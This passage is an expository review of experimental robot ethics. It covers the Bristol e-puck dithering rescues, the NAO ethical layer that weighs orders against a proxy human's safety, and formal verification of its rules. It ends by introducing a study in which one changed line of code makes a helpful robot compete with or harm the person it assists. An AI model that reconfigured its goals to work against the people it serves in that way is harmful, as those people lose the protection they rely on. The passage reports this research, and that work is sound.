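According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the e-puck version evaluated every action on its grid, whereas the NAO version sampled a smaller set of options. Both dithered, so the grid is unlikely to be the cause. A better explanation is that both versions chose repeatedly without remembering earlier choices. As of late 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a two-victim test with physical robots.

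### What a tie-break would change

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2. They did not, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule and partly because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

A tie-break alone would not have stopped the dithering. If A tossed a coin whenever the two rescues scored the same, it would toss again half a second later. Over ten cycles, it would choose the same proxy every time only about once in 500 runs. A fixed preference for H would do better, but only if A also treated nearly equal scores as equal. Otherwise, small measurement errors would still decide the choice in most cycles.

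A fixed preference also means the same individual loses every time. Something similar happened by accident when Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in software, the closest thing to a replication. They used a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step, and the robot could reach any square in one move. The first person never fell in, while the second fell in 72% of the time.

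The researchers had not told the robot to prefer the first person. It always moved first to the same far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its goal. From there, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so it couldn't drive straight to the rescue. Dennis and colleagues point out that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The program's way of choosing between those squares had nothing to do with ethics, but it determined which person would be at risk.

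### What a commitment rule would change

A reader of Winfield's blog post quoted a solution from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*. If two options would cause exactly the same amount of misery, an Asimov robot picks one at random and sticks to it. The random choice is fair to both people, and sticking to it prevents the dithering.

In their 2015 slides, Winfield and colleagues considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but dismissed this as "just as bad: from indecision to uni-decision". That seems too harsh, because such a robot would probably have saved somebody in the 14 failed runs. It might, however, chase someone who had already turned away from the hole, or ignore a third person in greater danger. It would also miss the double rescues unless it let go of the first proxy once that one was safe.

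A robot can also commit less rigidly. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, had studied dithering as a general problem for anything that divides its time between goals. Their simulated animals needed to eat and drink, and could groom each other or explore in the time left over. Without commitment, each animal left its food as soon as it was barely satisfied, soon had to come back, and never got round to grooming or exploring. A mechanism called a latch made it build up a reserve before moving on. This raised the average number of useful actions, such as eating or exploring, from 886 to 3,498 over 5,000 time steps.

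Rohlfshagen and Bryson then interrupted the animals by forcing them away from whatever they were using. With five interruptions each time an animal pursued a goal, a strict latch, which made the animal finish what it had started, produced 1,028 useful actions, compared with 2,666 for a flexible latch, which let the animal reconsider its priorities after an interruption.

These animals dithered because their needs kept returning, whereas A was choosing between two equal emergencies. Still, the flexible latch suggests that A should keep heading towards its chosen proxy until that proxy is safe or beyond reach, or until a clearly worse danger appears, and only then choose again. The engine could still update its predictions every half second to steer A, without A choosing again each time.

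Engineers have also tackled dithering on physical robots. Girard, in *Basal ganglia model embedded in a robot*, describes a robot that chose its actions using a model of a brain region thought to select actions in vertebrates. With this model, the robot avoided dithering and used less energy than when it simply took the highest-scoring action each time.

### What a different sum would change

The if-then rule refers to "the human", so when there are two people, somebody has to decide how to combine their scores. The table applies the original danger scores to a case where A has time to save only one of the two people. The rescued proxy gets a 4 and the other gets a 10.

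| How A combines the scores | Go to H | Go to H2 | Continue to goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 14 | 14 | 20 | Rescue one, but no preference |
| Take the worse one | 10 | 10 | 10 | Rescue nobody |
| Compare H's score first, then H2's | 4, then 10 | 10, then 4 | 10, then 10 | Always rescue H |

If A rates each action by the worse score, all the actions come out equally safe, because somebody gets a 10 whatever A does. A then drives on to its goal instead of rescuing anyone. Adding the scores avoids this, and Dennis and colleagues did so in their software version to minimise the number of people harmed. H and H2 still tie, however, so A could still switch between them every half second. Ranking the two individuals removes the tie, but A would then always abandon the same one.

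None of these methods includes memory, so they can't make A keep to its choice when the options are nearly equal. They can change what A prefers, and a good method would give A a clear preference if the dangers to H and H2 were clearly unequal.

### A moral dilemma or a control fault

Winfield asked whether this was the first experimental test of a robot facing an ethical dilemma. A news story that Georgia Tech reposted as *Ethical trap* (2015) had the headline "robot paralysed by choice of who to save", but robot A kept driving throughout and eventually reached its goal. In *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots* (2017), Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky examined the publicity and concluded that it was misleading to suggest the robot was making ethical decisions at all.

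The situation has the form of a dilemma, because A usually can't save both proxies and has no reason to prefer either. But that doesn't explain why it saved neither. Under almost any moral theory, someone who can't choose between two drowning strangers still has good reason to save one. A's own scoring also favoured rescuing a proxy over carrying on to the goal. In the 14 failed runs, A made a series of choices that each looked right at the time but together led to the result it was designed to avoid. That is a control fault, and a short memory of the last decision would probably fix most of it.

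When a reader objected that the robot had no mind to make up, Winfield admitted to "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence" but said that A does change its decision, if not its mind.

His case for leaving the choice to ethicists is stronger when the people in danger differ. If one is a child, is heading for a shallower hole, or walked towards the danger on purpose, a programmer has to decide whether and how much that matters. Even when both are strangers, tossing a coin is morally different from always saving the one on the left. None of these questions came up in the experiment, because H and H2 were identical robots at equal distances from the same hole.

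## A humanoid robot that weighs orders against safety

The e-puck that rescued other robots received no orders. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, programmed a humanoid robot to follow all three of Asimov's laws, including the one about obedience. They tested it in four experiments, with a second humanoid as the proxy human, and report no failures. Their printed formula accounts for the robot's behaviour in three of the experiments. In the fourth, the robot must disobey an order so that it can rescue the proxy, and the formula falls just short of making it do so.

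The paper appeared online in May 2017 and in print a year later, but the work began earlier. Winfield (2015) explained in *Towards ethical robots* that e-pucks were not ideal for studying how robots and people interact, so he and Vanderelst switched to humanoid NAO robots, which can speak and gesture. The two machines have almost nothing in common, so Vanderelst rewrote the whole consequence engine. In the first trials, the NAO did not yet speak or gesture and protected the proxy by standing in its way.

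### A fourth layer above the controller

Most robot controllers fit a three-level scheme. The top level sets goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks each goal into tasks, such as following a corridor and opening a door. The bottom level turns each task into movements, such as rotating a wrist joint. Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth level, the ethical layer, which predicts the outcomes of the robot's possible next actions and can permit, block or impose an action.

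The layer can check a proposal from any of the three levels. Its simulation includes a model of the controller, so it can predict which movements a goal would lead to and where they would end. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, explains why a robot should predict people's goals as well. Suppose a woman is running down a corridor with a package for room 221, and it is dangerous to open that door. A robot that only extends her current path would predict that she keeps running down the corridor, but one that knows where she is going can stop her before she reaches the door.

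Vanderelst and Winfield concede that people probably make ethical decisions with the same mental processes as any other decisions, but they favour a separate ethical layer for engineering reasons. The layer can check an action just before the robot carries it out, and engineers can inspect it without analysing the rest of the controller. The same design can also be used in different robots, with different rules for different jobs. Because the layer holds all the data behind each decision, a further module could put an explanation into words for a user or an accident investigator, though they did not build one.

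An ethical layer that can only veto actions cannot start a rescue, because some part of the robot has to propose it. In the 2016 design, a module inside the ethical layer could propose actions. If every option turned out badly, the layer would prompt the module to generate more, such as warning somebody before opening a door. In the 2017 paper, the ordinary controller proposes the actions instead.

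### Guessing where the proxy is going

The experiments took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Two small tables marked positions A and B, and Vanderelst and Winfield designated one position as dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, which wore clip-on helmets with reflective beads, and a desktop computer controlled them over wifi. The ethical robot could walk at about 0.08 metres per second and the proxy at 0.03, which made the proxy easier to intercept.

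Each robot turned its head towards the table it was walking to, and the ethical robot used this to infer the proxy's goal. It measured the angle between the proxy's gaze and the direction of each table, and chose the table with the smaller angle. For example, if the proxy was looking 10 degrees away from A and 50 degrees away from B, the ethical robot concluded that the proxy was going to A. This works when there are only two possible goals and the proxy always looks at the right one. It would fail for Winfield's usual example, a person staring at a phone.

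About once a second, the robot considered up to five places to go: the two tables and three evenly spaced points along the proxy's predicted path. It dropped any place that it could not reach before the proxy. If the proxy was standing still, only the two tables remained. The e-puck had tried 30 actions, but Vanderelst and Winfield cite research suggesting that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time. Because the researchers included three places where the robot would block the proxy's way, the robot did not have to discover that blocking could help.

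To predict the outcome of each option, the robot made four assumptions about the human:

- She walks in a straight line to her goal.
- She is less safe the closer she ends up to the dangerous position.
- She stops if she comes within 0.5 metres of the robot.
- She prefers the robot to follow her orders.

The robot assumed that it, too, would be less safe near the danger. To predict movements, its program extended two straight lines at the robots' current speeds and, if the robots came within 0.5 metres of each other, assumed that both would stop there. This did not require physics software like the e-pucks'. The proxy did stop at that distance, because it ran a routine that made it do so, but a person might walk round the robot instead.

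Vanderelst and Winfield use the fourth assumption to treat obedience as a matter of consequences instead of duty. Asimov's Second Law requires obedience for its own sake, whereas this robot counts disobedience as a bad outcome for the person who gave the order. This lets them include orders in the same sum as physical danger.

### From distance to a score

The robot calculates a safety value for itself and for the proxy from *d*, the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous position:

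safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (*d* − 0.25)))

At the dangerous position, *d* is 0 and the safety value is 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. It rises to 0.5 at 0.25 metres and 0.999 at 1 metre. The constant 0.25 sets the distance at which safety is halfway between its extremes, and the constant 10 sets how steeply it rises around that point. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both numbers arbitrarily and say that other values give similar results.

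Neither robot could reach a distance of 0, because the collision routine also stopped it half a metre from its target table, where the formula gives a safety of 0.92. The simulation left out this stop and placed any robot that completed its walk at the table itself. It therefore overestimated the danger, which is a safer error than underestimating it.

The robot then gives each option a score, in one of two ways:

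- **If the human's safety is above 0.75,** the score is the robot's own safety + 0.75 × the order value. The order value is 1 if the option obeys an order, −1 if it disobeys one, and 0 if there is no order.
- **If the human's safety is 0.75 or less,** the score is the human's safety, and nothing else counts.

The safety formula gives a value of 0.75 at a distance of 0.36 metres. The layer imposes the highest-scoring option only if its score is at least 0.2 above the next best, so that small measurement errors don't make the robot switch back and forth.

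Text copies of the paper garble the sign between the order value and 0.75. Only multiplication fits the third experiment, in which the robot rescues the proxy without receiving an order. If the formula subtracted 0.75, a rescue would score at most 0.25 and abandoning the proxy would score 0.08, a difference smaller than the required margin.

### The four experiments

In the first experiment, the proxy stood still and gave no order. The robot's initial goal was B, a dangerous position, but the ethical layer sent it to A instead. The second experiment was the same except that the proxy said "Go to location B", and the robot went to B despite the danger.

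In the third experiment, the proxy walked towards A, which was now the dangerous position, while the robot was heading for B. The robot left its path, blocked the proxy and then continued to B. The fourth experiment added a spoken order to go to B. The robot again went to block the proxy before carrying out the order. The four experiments cover self-protection and each of the three priorities in Asimov's laws: obedience over self-protection, human safety over self-protection, and human safety over obedience.

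The table shows the result of the printed rule in each case, assuming that a robot ends up at least a metre from the danger unless it walks to the dangerous table. For the two rescues, the alternative is to carry on to B.

| Experiment | What the robot did | Score | Score of the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Went to A, the safe position | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
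| 2. Obedience | Went to B, as ordered | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 3. Human safety | Blocked the proxy | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 4. Human safety against an order | Blocked the proxy | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

In the second experiment, obeying scores 0.08 for the robot's safety plus 0.75 for following the order, or 0.83. Going to A scores 1 for safety minus 0.75 for disobeying, or 0.25. In the fourth experiment, blocking the proxy also scores 0.25, because it keeps both robots safe but disobeys the order. Obeying lets the proxy reach the dangerous table, so it scores only 0.08, for the proxy's safety. Blocking therefore leads by 0.17, short of the 0.2 that the printed rule requires for the layer to intervene. Under that rule, the robot would walk to B while the proxy walked into danger.

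Even 0.17 is a best case. In the third experiment, the robot ended up closer to the danger than the proxy did, which lowers the rescue's score. If the robot ended up within 0.41 metres of the danger in the fourth experiment, obeying the order would score higher than the rescue.

The most likely explanation is that the paper doesn't describe exactly what the robots ran, perhaps because of a misprint. With a weight of 0.6 on the order value instead of 0.75, all four experiments would come out as reported. The paper has other slips, such as a sentence that calls B the safe position in the first experiment. In the 2016 version, the proxy counted as moving only above 0.05 metres per second, which is faster than it could walk; the later paper gives 0.005.

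Another possibility is that the robots used the rule from 2016. Under that rule, if the human has given an order or is in danger, an option's score is the human's safety alone. Otherwise it is her safety plus the robot's. The layer steps in if the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2. In the fourth experiment, a rescue that keeps the proxy out of danger would score at least 0.75, while obeying would score 0.08. The rule also gives the right result in the other three experiments. Vanderelst and Winfield deposited their code and data in Zenodo, a public research archive, and the code should show which rule the robots followed.

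The 0.2 margin is also a problem in the third experiment if "next best" means any other option. Blocking the proxy at one point on its path might score 1.00 and blocking it at the next point 0.97. The difference is less than 0.2, so the layer would impose neither. Presumably Vanderelst and Winfield meant a margin over what the robot was already doing.

More seriously, the printed rule compares numbers that measure different things. Suppose the robot could save the proxy only by standing at the dangerous position itself. The proxy would stop half a metre away and be safe, so the rescue would score 0.08, the robot's own safety. Letting the proxy walk into danger would also score 0.08. The robot would treat the two as equal and carry on to its goal, but Asimov's First Law requires the rescue. The 2016 rule handles this case correctly, scoring the rescue 1.00 and doing nothing 0.08.

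Orders produce a stranger result, because a robot that disobeys one can score higher by stopping the proxy closer to the danger. Stopping the proxy 0.3 metres away scores 0.62, while stopping it at a completely safe distance scores at most 0.25 because the penalty for disobedience then applies. A programmer could avoid such results by ranking the robot's priorities in the order of Asimov's laws. The robot would compare the human's safety first, consider orders only among options that are equally safe for her, and consider its own safety last.

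Vanderelst and Winfield ran five trials of each of the first three experiments but don't state the number for the fourth. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. In 2016 they reported a variation of the fourth experiment in which A was safe and B was dangerous. The robot went to B as ordered, so the proxy's movement alone did not make it disobey.

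### A spoken warning

In the four experiments, the robot protected the proxy from danger only by getting in its way. In his 2018 review, Winfield briefly describes an extension in which the robot can also call out "danger!" If the proxy answers "ok, understood", the robot reclassifies the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it walk on into the danger zone. He doesn't say how many trials he ran.

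The robot still predicts that the proxy will reach the danger, but no longer tries to prevent this. Asimov's First Law makes no exception for people who know the risk, so the extension gives up part of the law to respect a person's choice. Without the extension, the robot could be accused of paternalism.

A warning also works from across a room, where a slow robot might not get in front of somebody in time. But "ok, understood" is weak evidence that a person has understood, because people say "ok" without looking up. Tests with a proxy programmed to give the right answer can't show how often that happens. The robot already tracks gaze, so it could at least check whether the person then looks towards the danger.

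### Simulated outcomes or logical constraints

Vanderelst and Winfield contrast their method with earlier designs that relied on logic, such as the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed for military robots capable of lethal force. They took from Arkin the idea of a separate ethical layer above the controller. In the logical approach, as they describe it, a program reasons with symbols to check whether the robot's behaviour satisfies constraints that people set in advance. A ban on firing at hospitals would be one such constraint. The NAO instead predicts where everyone will end up and scores the result.

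As with the e-pucks, prediction saves designers from listing every hazard beforehand. A rule such as "keep people away from table A" becomes useless when the danger moves to table B, whereas the NAO ran the same code wherever the danger was. A robot could look up the usual result of each action in a stored list, which takes less computation, but the list wouldn't help in situations nobody had recorded. Scores also let a robot choose the less bad option when every option breaks some rule. In the fourth experiment, the robot had to either disobey an order or let the proxy come to harm, so a checker that absolutely prohibited both would reject every option.

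Logic can handle that case as well if the programmer ranks the constraints. The ranking would be easy to see, because "Human safety comes before orders" is a single line in a logical program. Vanderelst and Winfield spread this ranking over a threshold, a weight and a margin, and the numbers in the printed version don't produce it. Their 2016 rule also had an unforeseen effect. With two proxies in danger, the robot went to save the slower one, which was farther from harm. Dennis and colleagues had warned in 2015 that nobody can be certain that a robot with such a governor takes the most ethical option.

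Simulation and logic are less opposed than the paper's contrast suggests. A robot that must not allow harm has to predict whether harm will occur before it can apply that constraint, and the NAO's scoring rule is a pair of if-then statements. Vanderelst and Winfield offer simulation as a supplement to logic.

A simulator may contribute little even when consequences matter most. The 2016 paper's example of a practical use is a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot should accept her decision only if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both small. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a health worker or a database could supply those figures. The ethical layer would then apply a threshold to someone else's prediction rather than simulate two bodies in a room.

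As of late 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated the four NAO experiments. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that very few scholars were working on machine ethics. The main successor, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), came from the Bristol group and its collaborators. It kept Asimov's laws and the separate ethical layer, but expressed the laws as explicit logical rules that a computer could check.

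## Checking the ethical choice by formal proof

The formula that Vanderelst and Winfield published for their NAO robot gives a score of 0.25 both to a rescue that disobeys an order and to an option that leaves the person about 14 centimetres from the danger. An investigator who found 0.25 in the robot's records couldn't tell which of the two it stood for.

Scores also make automatic checking difficult. A distance can take infinitely many values, so a program can't try them all. In 2015 and 2019, Winfield and several computer scientists replaced the single score with explicit rules and used software to check the robot's choice in every case the rules distinguish.

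### How a checker searches every case

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. One method is model checking, in which software checks every possible run of the program, or of a simplified model of it, for violations of the property. Ordinary testing covers only the runs that testers thought to try. If the model checker finds a violation, it shows that run as a counterexample.

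Suppose a robot can swerve or carry on, and its simulation predicts for each option whether a person falls into a hole. The robot's rule is to swerve if only swerving keeps her safe, and otherwise to carry on. We want to check that the robot never chooses an option in which she falls when the other would keep her safe. Each of the two predictions can be a fall or no fall, so there are four cases to check.

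| Prediction if robot swerves | Prediction if robot carries on | Robot's choice | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Carry on | Yes |
| Safe | Falls | Swerve | Yes |
| Falls | Safe | Carry on | Yes |
| Falls | Falls | Carry on | Yes, because neither option saves her |

The checker runs the rule on all four cases and finds no violation, which proves the property. If a programmer had made the robot carry on every time, the checker would have stopped at the second row and displayed it.

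The checker supplies every combination of predictions, including ones that may never occur, instead of simulating a person or a floor. The proof therefore holds whatever the simulation predicts, but it doesn't show that any prediction is true.

### From scores to ordered outcomes

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the e-puck's consequence engine in 2015 so that they could check it. For each action, a simulator gives the new engine a list of outcomes, such as "human, hole" or "robot, collision", each with a severity. Because humans rank above robots, the engine first adds up the severities for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it does the same for robots.

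The engine still uses numbers, but it never adds harm to a human and harm to a robot together, so a benefit to the robot can't make up for harm to a human. Progress towards the goal can't either, because a separate part of the program evaluates it only after the engine has discarded the other actions.

Dennis and colleagues used the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which works on programs written in Java. The original engine was in Python, so they had to build new versions of both the engine and its surroundings. The prototype took less than a week to build.

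Dennis and colleagues first checked the robot in the small grid world where the second of two simulated people fell into the hole 72% of the time. The model checker AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell, because the robot's first move could leave the hole between the robot and the second person. They then tried a weaker property: if a person is in danger and the robot has a safe path to her, she doesn't fall. AJPF proved this for both people.

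The 72% came from PRISM, another checker, which calculates probabilities. It doesn't contradict the proof, because a robot can satisfy this property by standing where it can't help. The percentage applies only to the grid world and doesn't predict how often the physical e-pucks would fail.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine on its own. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. They used AJPF to prove that if the engine selects an action in which the human falls, she also falls in all the others, and that if it selects one in which the robot falls, then in every other action the robot falls, the human falls or the human collides with something.

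The engine therefore shares a flaw of Winfield's original rule, since it treats even slight harm to a human as worse than the loss of the robot. The proof confirms that the engine follows its priorities, including this questionable one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express an exception for a particularly bad outcome for the robot, or rank the same outcome differently in different contexts. The engine also considers only one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless action will leave it with only harmful ones.

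The 65,536 combinations also leave out cases in which an action harms several people in the same way. Under Winfield's original severities of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, colliding with three people would have a total severity of 12, so the engine would let one person fall instead. The first theorem would then no longer hold.

### Rules that a person can read

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (*Proceedings of the IEEE*, 2019) learned from the earlier study that it is hard to extract an accurate model of an ethical module from Python code when the module is tightly embedded in a larger program. They therefore designed the ethical layer of a NAO robot from the start so that it could be checked.

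The NAO robot's ethical module used belief-desire-intention (BDI) reasoning, a style of programming based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act for reasons. Beliefs are the information the program currently holds, such as an entry recording that danger is close, and they may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, finds a rule whose condition matches them and carries out that rule. The NAO's module used beliefs and rules but no goals, because it only had to choose between options.

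The layer first simulates the destinations that the ordinary controller proposes. If all of them would leave the proxy human too close to danger, a planner adds three points on the proxy's path: the earliest one the robot can reach in time, and two farther along. The ethical module then compares the options in pairs, in a fixed order:

1. It prefers the option that keeps the human farther from danger.
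2. If the options are equal on that, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to the place it has orders to reach.
3. If they are still equal, it prefers the one that keeps the robot farther from danger.
4. As a tie-break, it prefers a shorter walk if the human is close to danger, because the NAO may fall over. Otherwise it prefers to reach the proxy's path earlier and wait there, which leaves more room for errors in timing.

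Each of the first three comparisons has a threshold. For example, if both options keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, they count as equally safe for her. This stops small measurement errors from changing the choice. Orders affect the choice only when safety doesn't decide it, so an order can't outweigh the human's safety. Unlike the earlier NAO formula, this method has no weights that a programmer could get wrong, though someone still has to choose the thresholds.

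Bremner, Dennis and colleagues repeated the four earlier NAO experiments with the new layer, and the robot again followed the priorities in Asimov's laws. Each published result comes from a single trial, which they describe as representative of several.

When the robot rescued the proxy without an order, it could go to either of two tables or to one of three points on the proxy's path. Going to either table or to the last point on the path would have let the proxy get too close to danger. Going to either of the other two points would have kept the proxy safe, and the robot chose the one that kept itself farther from danger. It misjudged the walking times and approached the proxy from the side instead of the front, but the proxy still stopped.

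For a fifth experiment, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added the tie-breaks and also reduced the danger threshold to 1 metre. The robot chose a later point, where it would have longer to wait, and this time it met the proxy on its path. However, the rescue took place much closer to the danger.

### A flight recorder for decisions

The ethical layer also kept the kind of log that Winfield and Jirotka had proposed as an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. For every decision, it recorded the time, the robots' positions, the options and their predicted results, the module's beliefs, the rule it applied and the outcome of each comparison.

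The explanation above of why the robot chose one point over another comes from such a log. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues could see from it that the two points were equally safe for the proxy and that the robot's own safety decided between them, which they could not have learned from a single score of 0.25.

A log records what the robot computed, but it can't establish whether the person was really in danger, and it helps only those who can read it. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues note that makers of partly autonomous vehicles have so far let only their own experts see the recorded data, and they argue for outside scrutiny. They did not test whether ordinary users could understand the NAO's logs. Winfield has separately proposed robots that explain themselves through stories.

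### What the 2019 proof covers

To check the ethical module, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote software that automatically translates its Python rules into a form AJPF can search. They then checked three properties based on Asimov's laws. Whenever the robot chooses one option over another:

- the rejected option is not safer for the human;
- if the rejected option would have obeyed an order better, it is more dangerous for the human;
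- if the rejected option is safer for the robot, it is either more dangerous for the human or worse at obeying the order.

With two options, the checker took less than a minute for each property and went through 1,192 program states. With three options, the researchers gave up after a week. Two options form one pair, and the module can rate either option better, or neither, on each of three measures, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations before the tie-breaks. Three options form three pairs, giving 27³, or 19,683, combinations.

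Many of these combinations are impossible, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. No option is best then, so the module chooses nothing, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample to the property that the robot always chooses something. After the researchers excluded circular comparisons, AJPF proved this property and the three based on Asimov's laws. The Asimov properties each took between 64 and 76 hours and involved about 1.7 million states.

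In a supplement, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue on paper that real distances and times can't produce such circles. They also assume that no two options have exactly the same value. If two options tied on every measure, the module would choose neither.

The robot sometimes compared five options, more than the checker ever examined. This matters little, because the chosen option has to beat each of the others separately, so the argument for one pair extends to any number of options.

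Bremner, Dennis and colleagues believe this was the first formally verified ethical robot, at least in a simple laboratory scenario, although they verified only one of its modules.

| Question about the robot | Does the proof answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the module apply the laws in the right order, given the comparisons? | Yes |
| Does the code compare the distances correctly? | No |
| Does the simulation correctly predict where everyone will end up? | No |
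| Does a series of choices add up to a rescue? | No |
| Are these the right laws? | No |

Two apparent misprints in the accepted manuscript reverse the inequalities in the formal definition of a "preferable" distance, so a robot built from that definition would prefer to leave the human closer to danger. The real robot did the opposite. If its code had contained the same mistake, AJPF could not have caught it, because AJPF takes the result of each comparison as given.

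The formula for the third property uses the human's danger where the explanation beside it refers to the robot's. As printed, the property applies only when the module picks the option more dangerous for the human, which it never does, so a checker would confirm the formula whether or not the robot protects itself.

The proof also wouldn't detect dithering like the e-puck's, because it covers each choice separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) raises this as a general weakness of consequence engines and similar modules, which judge single actions or short plans. It proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable.

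Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They aim instead to show that it acts "for the right reasons", which for the NAO means following the order of the laws, given what it believes.

### Difficulties that a proof leaves behind

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Dennis and Fisher describe six difficulties that would remain even if philosophers agreed on a moral theory. A robot has to balance several ethical considerations, draw on different kinds of evidence, often decide within a fraction of a second, and propose actions as well as veto them. People also need to be able to understand and verify its reasoning.

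The need for different kinds of evidence is a particular problem for the Bristol approach, because a simulator can predict a fall but is of little use for predicting whether an action will interfere with someone's free will. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. Simulating the smoker's movements would not show whether he knows the risks, so the robot might first have to ask him, and leave him alone if he knows them.

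The rules also multiply quickly. Dennis and Fisher cite a simulated care robot that had only six possible actions, yet its ethical principle divided situations into 13 regions. Programmers can make mistakes in coding so many rules, and the rules may not express what people value.

Dennis and Fisher propose an "ethical arbiter", a module of explicit rules that receives evidence from separate modules for matters such as safety and privacy. Engineers could verify the arbiter separately from the evidence. Dennis and Fisher say this design doesn't solve any of the six difficulties by itself. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots that handle objects, combining learned estimates of risk with explicit rules. A proof about those rules would leave the learned estimates unchecked.

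### Verification in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated either study, but researchers still use the same tools. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used the BDI language Gwendolen to write a safety agent for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The agent's only rule is to stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF can check the Gwendolen code that a robot will run, whereas in 2019 it checked a translation.

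AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF can't handle explicit times, so the theorem sets no deadline. The theorem would also hold if the brakes failed, because right after sending the stop command, the agent adds the belief that it has stopped.

Benjumea and colleagues also used another tool to prove that their model of the program between the agent and the wheels replaces every movement command with zero speed once the agent sends a stop request. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles into the real robot's path, and it stopped every time. They warn that stopping isn't always safe, for instance if the robot stops beside a hazard.

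Other researchers check a robot's behaviour against a wider range of rules. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and apply model checking to a drone case study. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues enforce rules while the robot is running. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. In 750 tests with random conditions, their program always selected the action the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. They also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot.

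Under that rule, when a patient stops exercising too soon, the robot first encourages them to continue. If it has already done so, it asks how they want to proceed. It checks for a physical problem only after giving encouragement, and if it finds one, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. A patient in pain might therefore get encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe problems to another part of the robot's program. The 750 tests can't be used to judge whether the rule is good, because the rules are their standard of correct behaviour.

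Model checkers can find some faults in the rules themselves. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) uses one to find pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and rules made redundant by another. But a set of rules can be consistent and still be bad. Susan and Michael Anderson have suggested an "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as comparing a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This tests the content of the rules, but only in the dilemmas it includes, and ethicists may disagree about the answers.

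## The same robot made competitive or harmful

Proving that a robot follows its ethical rules doesn't protect people if someone later changes the rules. In a 2014 BBC radio interview, Justin Webb asked Winfield whether, if he could make an ethical robot, he could also make an unethical one. The answer was yes, but Winfield wrote in a 2016 Robohub article, *The dark side of ethical robots*, that he hadn't realised how easy it would be. In the paper *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) changed a single line of code to turn a helpful NAO robot into one that competed with the proxy human or made it lose.

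### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, moves the cups around and takes bets on where the ball is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a player with a robot assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision reveals the ball. Walter points to the correct cup and stops her if she is about to choose the wrong one.

In the physical version, one NAO was the assistant and another stood in for the player. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The experimenters told the assistant which button was correct at the start of each trial, instead of giving it X-ray vision. They also chose which button the player's stand-in would walk to. Pressing the correct button counted as a reward and pressing the wrong one as a penalty, whichever robot did it.

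The assistant started between the buttons and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. An ethical layer like the one in the earlier NAO experiments predicted the result of each action, but it inferred the proxy's goal from the direction the proxy was moving instead of from its gaze. It also assumed that if the assistant pointed to a button, the proxy would abandon its own choice and go there, as it was programmed to do.

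### One formula, three robots

To score the outcomes, Vanderelst and Winfield reused the safety formula from the earlier experiments, but measured each robot's distance from the wrong button instead of from a dangerous position. The score rises from 0.08 on the wrong button to 0.92 at half a metre, where a blocked robot stops, and to almost 1 at a metre. The layer calculates one score for the proxy and one for the assistant. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed determines how these two scores become the value of an action:

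- **Ethical robot:** the value is the proxy's score.
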